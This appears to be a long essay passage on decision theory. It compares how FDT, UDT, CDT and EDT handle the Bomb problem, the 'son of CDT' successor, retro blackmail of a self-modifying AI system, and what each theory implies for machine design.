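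Wei Dai asked what the simulated man saw. If he saw an empty Left box, the forecast doesn't depend on what the real man would do on seeing a bomb. UDT then recommends taking Left if it is empty and Right if it isn't, and the objection no longer applies. If the simulated man saw a bomb, anyone who sees a bomb might be the simulation. Another commenter thought the man should take Left because he is almost certainly the simulation. He is if he was going to take Left anyway, since his simulation always sees a bomb and the real man sees one only if the predictor makes a mistake. But if he was going to take Right, the real man will almost always see a bomb too. He should then think it about equally likely that he is real, and he shouldn't accept an even chance of burning to death to save $100.

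Someone else said the man should ignore the note, since he can't know whether it is true.

In July 2026, the author who proposed "commitment theory" published a tighter version. It is still set at the end of the universe, with no other agents and no later predictions, but it changes four details:

| Change | What it removes |
|---|---|
| The predictor forecasts what the man will do on seeing a bomb in Left | Uncertainty about which situation the forecast was about |
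| The story no longer mentions a simulation | The suggestion that the man might be simulated |
| Both boxes are transparent, and there is no note | Doubt about whether the note is true |
| Right contains a glitter bomb that takes hours to clean up, instead of costing $100 | The oddity of charging money to the last person alive |

The Bomb case doesn't mention a simulation, but it doesn't rule one out. Neal argued that only a detailed simulation could make a predictor 99.99% accurate, and the predictor in Bomb is far more accurate than that.

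One of MacAskill's commenters suggested replacing the bomb with a $1,000 fine and letting the predictor err more often, because people reason badly about tiny chances of something horrible. If the predictor is 99% accurate and works from a brain scan, the numbers are the same as in the example of the blackmailer and the pill, with Left in place of refusing and Right in place of paying. FDT still recommends Left, so anyone who suspects that the bomb is distorting their judgment can consider this version instead.

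### The two calculations

Let D be how bad burning to death is for the man, measured in dollars, and keep the $100 price for Right. Assume that if he finds Left empty, he takes it for free. Before the prediction, the expected losses are:

Take Right on seeing a bomb: (1 − 10⁻²⁴) × $100, or almost exactly $100

Take Left on seeing a bomb: 10⁻²⁴ × D

Left is the better policy unless D is more than about $10²⁶, which is roughly a trillion years of the world's current economic output. FDT would also recommend Right to someone who thinks that no sum of money could make up for any chance of such a death, because D would then have no limit. But hardly anyone lives that way, since people will cross a street to pick up $100, and the risk of dying while doing so is far greater than 10⁻²⁴.

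Once he has seen the bomb, the losses are:

Take Right: $100

Take Left: D

Neither calculation contains a mistake. The first gives a weight of 10⁻²⁴ to the possibility that a man who would take Left finds a bomb, while the second treats the bomb as certain. FDT and UDT use the first calculation and CDT and EDT use the second, so the disagreement is about updating rather than about causal versus evidential reasoning.

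Garfinkel described a variant with a larger reward. A predictor puts $1 million in a transparent box if he expects you to open it and a bomb if he doesn't, and he is wrong about once in a trillion predictions. You see a bomb. If you open the box you will die painfully, and if you walk away you will live a long life. Before the prediction, it is better to be someone who would open the box unless death is worse than losing about $10¹⁸. Garfinkel thought it would be rational to take a pill in advance that made you such a person, but deeply irrational to open the box. He saw nothing odd in holding both views, because he had a strong intuition that people shouldn't knowingly make things worse and almost no intuition against committing to a policy that will sometimes do so.

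### What both sides accept

By this point, the two sides agree about a great deal:

- Both calculations are correct.
- If the man can bind himself to Left before the prediction, he should, as long as D is below the threshold.
- People who would take Left on seeing a bomb almost never see one.
- If this man takes Left, he will burn to death, and nobody in his world will be better off.

The remaining disagreement is about whether someone who sees the bomb should still follow the calculation that was correct before the prediction. We can state it without the word "rational" by asking which box he should take.

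Wei Dai suggested that the man's aims may have changed. On this account, before he looked, he cared about what would happen to him whether or not there was a bomb. Now that he has seen the bomb, he no longer cares about the version of himself who finds an empty box. Dai thought that people naturally change in this way, and that this makes the case for UDT less of a "slam-dunk". In the comments on MacAskill's post, he added that a man who cares only about his present self, and never committed himself to taking Left, could claim that taking Right is rational for him. Dai wasn't sure how to reply to such a man. He thought this was less of a problem for AI, because he saw no sense in building a machine with such selfish values.

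This is a significant concession from the person who first proposed UDT. It suggests that the disagreement about Bomb is partly about what people value. But it doesn't help an advocate of FDT who thinks that even someone with ordinary selfish aims should take Left.

### How the man came to face the bomb

Abram Demski, also in the comments, begins his defense of Left by arguing that nobody should pose a decision problem without a well-specified way of putting agents into it, which he calls the problem's construction. He would then judge agents by how well they handle the whole construction. In Bomb, the construction includes a predictor who almost never errs, so the story implies that things could have gone differently. Under the story's assumptions, someone who would take Left has only a 10⁻²⁴ chance of being in the man's position.

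On this view, objecting that the man burns to death is like objecting to a good bet because it lost. Demski imagines a gambler who accepts excellent odds, loses on a trillion-trillion-to-one chance, and complains that the bet no longer looks rational.

Demski also explains why the two sides may not see the same problem. Suppose the description said only that Left contains a bomb and Right costs $100. Under CDT and EDT, this is the same problem as Bomb, since nothing relevant to those theories has changed, but under FDT it is a completely different problem. FDT would presumably recommend Right, because no forecast depends on the choice. Demski compares this to a distinction in game theory, where UDT selects the strategy with the highest expected payoff from the beginning of the game, while CDT requires a strategy that is also best from every later point onward. He admits that this comparison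 covers only games with one player and no uncertainty about mathematics.

The comparison with gambling is imperfect because a gambler who has lost usually has to pay, while the man in front of the boxes can still get out of his bet for $100. Another commenter, who worked at MIRI, described a bet that the loser can also get out of. A good predictor offers you $2 against your $1 on a fair coin, but will pay you only if he expects that you would pay him. You call heads, the coin lands tails, and you can walk away without consequences. A policy of paying is worth 50 cents per toss on average, and a policy of walking away is worth nothing. This is a fairer comparison, but it has the same structure as counterfactual mugging, so people who would take Right will probably also walk away.

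Demski had commented on a draft that FDT is supposed to do well in expected utility judged by the probabilities one starts with, and MacAskill replied in the post itself. He found it striking that Yudkowsky and Soares never mention this standard. He didn't find the standard compelling, and he used the avocado and hummus sandwiches example to argue that FDT doesn't meet it anyway. More generally, he saw little reason to judge an agent by how it does in possible worlds it isn't in. He added that CDT and EDT could also do well by that test, depending on which worlds one is allowed to pick.

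Demski granted that the FDT paper should have stated the standard, and he gave a good answer about the sandwiches. He also denied that the theories are on a par. If CDT and EDT agents could choose a procedure for later problems, they would often choose FDT over their own theory, whereas an FDT agent would keep FDT.

Demski's rule about constructions seems reasonable, since it's natural to ask how often people end up in a situation when the story includes an error rate. But a causal decision theorist can follow the rule, agree that people who take Left rarely see a bomb, and still tell this man to take Right. The construction gives the probabilities for both calculations, but it doesn't determine which one he should act on.

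### The exchange in 2026

The June 2026 post *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* returns to the original Bomb case and says that FDT tells people to set themselves on fire "for no benefit". Defenders of FDT have called this wording unfair, because the benefit comes from having a decision algorithm that takes Left. The post replies that when the man acts, he already knows everything that taking Left will bring about, and none of it is good for him.

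The post adds a case in which the benefit comes thirty years before the sacrifice. A predictor puts everyone in the world into a deep sleep and simulates each of them. He wakes only the people he expects to cut off one of their own legs thirty years later, and he is 99.9% accurate. You are one of the people he woke, and the thirty years have passed. If waking is worth 10 to you and a leg is worth 1, then people who would cut off a leg average 8.99 and people who wouldn't average 0.01. The author says FDT therefore recommends cutting. He thinks this is crazy, since the chance that you are awake is already 100%.

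This case closely resembles Parfit's hitchhiker, but nobody receives the leg, so keeping a promise to a rescuer can't be a reason to give it up.

A commenter replied that arguments about what an act achieves "at this point" rely on CDT, and would also support two-boxing in the standard Newcomb's problem. This isn't quite right, because the author assumes only that people should use what they have observed. An evidential decision theorist can accept that and still take one box in the standard problem, where the agent can't see what the opaque box holds.

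Another reader asked why an FDT agent couldn't follow the rule "take Left unless you see evidence of a bomb". In the tightened version, that rule leads the predictor to put a bomb in Left.

The author also appeals to expert opinion. He first wrote that one academic decision theorist accepted FDT, then corrected the number to zero. A commenter objected that many accomplished philosophers now work in industry, and that a significant share accept some version of FDT. Both offer only impressions, and experts have already considered the arguments, so counting experts adds little to the arguments themselves.

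The author concedes one point, that something like FDT might describe the dispositions people would want to have, depending on what the world is like. He regards this as a separate question, along with how to program an AI. People agree less about the answer than they appear to, but if they fully agreed, the dispute about Bomb would concern only what to say to a man who will almost certainly never exist.

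### Son of CDT

Yudkowsky and Soares say that, as far as they know, FDT is reflectively stable in fair problems, meaning that an agent who follows it wouldn't choose to stop. For example, an FDT agent who receives a blackmail letter wouldn't want to switch to CDT just long enough to pay, because agents who would do that are the ones who get letters. The game between the guard and the inmate is an exception for the main version of FDT.

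CDT, by contrast, is self-effacing. An agent who follows it would build a successor that people in this debate call "son of CDT". This successor is not an FDT agent, though people often assume it would be.

Arbital's *Son of CDT* explains how this successor behaves in Newcomb's problem. Suppose a CDT agent finishes building it at noon.

- If the predictor examines the successor at one o'clock, the successor takes one box.
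- If the predictor examined the parent at eleven o'clock, and worked out from that what the successor would do, the successor takes both boxes.

The reasons are the same as for the engineer who had to build a machine for Newcomb's problem. The successor therefore acts as if it controls things that depend on its decision and come causally after its creation, and it ignores correlations with anything earlier. *Can you control the past* points out that this holds even if the earlier predictor could foresee the whole redesign, and concludes that a CDT agent has no real way to fix itself.

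One participant in a later discussion doubted this. He considered a machine that is designed only to make paperclips, uses CDT, and can hand control to a successor at seven in the morning. A successor that took every correlation into account would get more resources from predictors, and so make more paperclips, than one that ignored correlations from before seven. He suggested that the machine would therefore choose the first. It would if creating the successor made the predictor revise her forecast, and the participant agreed that he had been assuming this. If the forecast stays the same, CDT gives the machine no reason to build a successor that takes its correlation with the forecast into account.

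The same point applies to Bomb. The calculation that favors Left assumes that the prediction has not yet been made, but the predictor is long dead. Suppose an engineer is designing a machine to face boxes that the predictor prepared before dying. The predictor made her forecast by modeling how the engineer would reason. An engineer who follows CDT will build a machine that takes Right when it sees a bomb, because her design can't change what is in Left, while one who follows FDT will build a machine that takes Left. The two theories disagree about what to build for the same reason that they disagree about what the man should do.

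### Retro blackmail

*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015) describes a case in which a CDT agent can redesign itself before anyone threatens it and still ends up paying. An AI researcher has a copy of a wealthy AI system's original source code. She can release a virus that will harm the system unless it pays her, but she will do so only if she is confident that it will pay. After she gets the code, but before she decides, the system has a chance to rewrite itself, and she takes this into account.

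To make the stakes concrete, suppose the virus would do $150 million of damage and the researcher will demand $100 million to stop it. A system that follows CDT reasons like this:

1. The researcher will decide by studying the original code. She already has her copy, and nothing the system does now will change it.
2. Rewriting itself to refuse therefore can't make her less likely to release the virus.
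3. If she does release it, a system that refuses will lose $150 million and a system that pays will lose $100 million.
4. The rewrite has no possible benefit and might cost $50 million, so the system leaves its willingness to pay as it is.

The researcher can follow this reasoning too, so she concludes that the system will pay, releases the virus and collects $100 million. According to *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, CDT recommends paying here, and so does every procedure that a CDT agent would change itself into. EDT is also unstable when agents can modify themselves, for similar reasons.

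If the system followed FDT, it would treat the researcher's reasoning about its code as depending on its own decision. It would refuse, and she would foresee this and leave it alone.

In the earlier engineer example, the predictor examined the finished machine, but here the researcher examines only the original code. If an engineer writes that code before the researcher gets it, then under CDT she should make the system refuse from the start. The problem arises for a system that already follows CDT and has to redesign itself after someone has read its code. A human designer who accepts CDT would be in the same position only if someone had already predicted her in enough detail to foresee her designs, which has probably never happened.

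### Where the designs differ

In their 2019 exchange, Bensinger used the retro blackmail problem to argue against Garfinkel. He argued that son of CDT gets less utility than FDT and also lacks the feature that made CDT attractive, since it will sometimes knowingly make things worse.

Garfinkel replied that "gets less utility" is ambiguous. By definition, son of CDT is the design whose adoption would cause the largest increase in expected utility, so no design does better on a causal calculation. Another design may do better on an evidential calculation, or on FDT's, because a decision about what to build can be correlated with things it doesn't cause. But someone who accepts CDT will reject those calculations, so they can't show that CDT is wrong. Bensinger suggested comparing actual average utility instead. Garfinkel answered that nobody calls a reckless gambler rational for getting lucky,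 and that FDT also evaluates decisions by expected utility.

This defense of CDT is consistent, but it requires giving up the idea that everyone agrees about design. Garfinkel later became less sure that the choice of criterion makes little difference to AI design. He still thought all the criteria favor making twins that cooperate with each other. But he allowed that there might be "genuine divergences" in other situations where agents cooperate without affecting each other, and said his thoughts on this weren't settled.

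In one such situation, two companies each design a machine, and the machines will play a prisoner's dilemma against each other. The design teams have similar training and reason in similar ways, but neither the teams nor the machines will see each other's designs. A causal decision theorist on one team will point out that the team's design has no effect on the other team's, and will recommend a machine that defects. An advocate of FDT who thinks both teams are reasoning in much the same way will recommend one that cooperates.

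The table compares what CDT and FDT recommend to a designer. The FDT recommendations assume that the forecast, or the other team's design, depends on the same reasoning as the designer's choice.

| Situation | Design under CDT | Design under FDT |
|---|---|---|
| The Newcomb predictor will examine the finished machine | One-boxer | One-boxer |
| The Newcomb predictor has already examined the designer | Two-boxer | One-boxer |
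| A dead predictor prepared Bomb after modeling the designer | Takes Right on seeing a bomb | Takes Left on seeing a bomb |
| A blackmailer already has the original code of a system that is redesigning itself | Pays | Refuses |
| A similar team is designing the other player in a prisoner's dilemma | Defects | Cooperates |

Most discussions of which agent to build cover only the first situation, where the theories agree. In the second, an evidential decision theorist who hasn't seen the boxes would agree with FDT, because building a one-boxer is good evidence that the predictor expected a one-boxer. CDT and EDT therefore disagree about which agent to build, just as they disagree about how many boxes to take.

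FDT's entries depend on an account of logical dependence that nobody yet knows how to give. If the two teams are only somewhat alike, for instance, FDT may give no clear recommendation. This is a reason to doubt that FDT's advice is complete, but it gives us no reason to think that the advice matches CDT's.

This disagreement remains even if we call one project "decision theory" and the other "AI design". Suppose two engineers are specifying how a system may rewrite itself, and they know that outsiders have copies of an earlier version. They may agree never to use the word "rational" and both want only to protect the owner's money. If one accepts CDT and the other FDT, they will still disagree about whether the new version should pay a blackmailer who has read the old one.
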